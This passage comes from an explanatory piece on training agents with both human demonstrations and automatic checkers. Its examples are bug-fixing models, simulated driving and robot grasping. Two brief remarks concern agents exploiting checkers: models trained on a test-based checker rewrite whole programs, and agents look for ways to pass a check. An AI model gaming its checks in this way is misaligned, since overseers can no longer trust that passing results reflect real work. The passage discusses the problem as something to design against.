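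The demonstrations in this experiment came from another language model, o4-mini, so it doesn't test human input. A second experiment used programmers' bug fixes. The checker ran a set of tests, and models trained on the checker alone often rewrote the whole program. Models trained on demonstrations alone made small edits like a programmer's but seldom fixed more bugs. Training on both raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small. A programmer's fix shows what a good edit looks like, but a model can imitate it without learning why it works.

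### When a simple reward adds information

A simple reward adds little when people can already show the agent nearly everything it needs. In MetaDrive, for example, cars trained with PVP completed at least as many trips without the simulator's reward as with it.

A reward adds more when the best action is one that people wouldn't choose or can't perform. HIL-SERL's robots worked faster than policies that imitated people because the reward could score movements that nobody had demonstrated. A person watching could have approved of those movements afterwards, but would have had to notice small gains in speed over hundreds of attempts.

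Differences in reliability are even harder to see. Suppose a robot can grasp a part from the left, which works 90% of the time, or from the right, which works 95% of the time. An operator who is used to grasping from the left will keep correcting the robot toward that grasp. Detecting the difference reliably takes roughly 430 attempts with each grasp, or about two and a half hours in total at ten seconds per attempt. An automatic success check collects this evidence during ordinary training, so a person doesn't have to keep count.

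The check has to remain accurate when the agent looks for ways to pass it. The agent also has to succeed sometimes, and this is often the first thing it needs human help with. A satellite navigation receiver can confirm that the car has completed its 40 km trip, and over many trips its record could show that changing lanes late makes the car miss one exit in twenty. The record doesn't show how closely the car passed a cyclist, so a person or another sensor has to supply that information.
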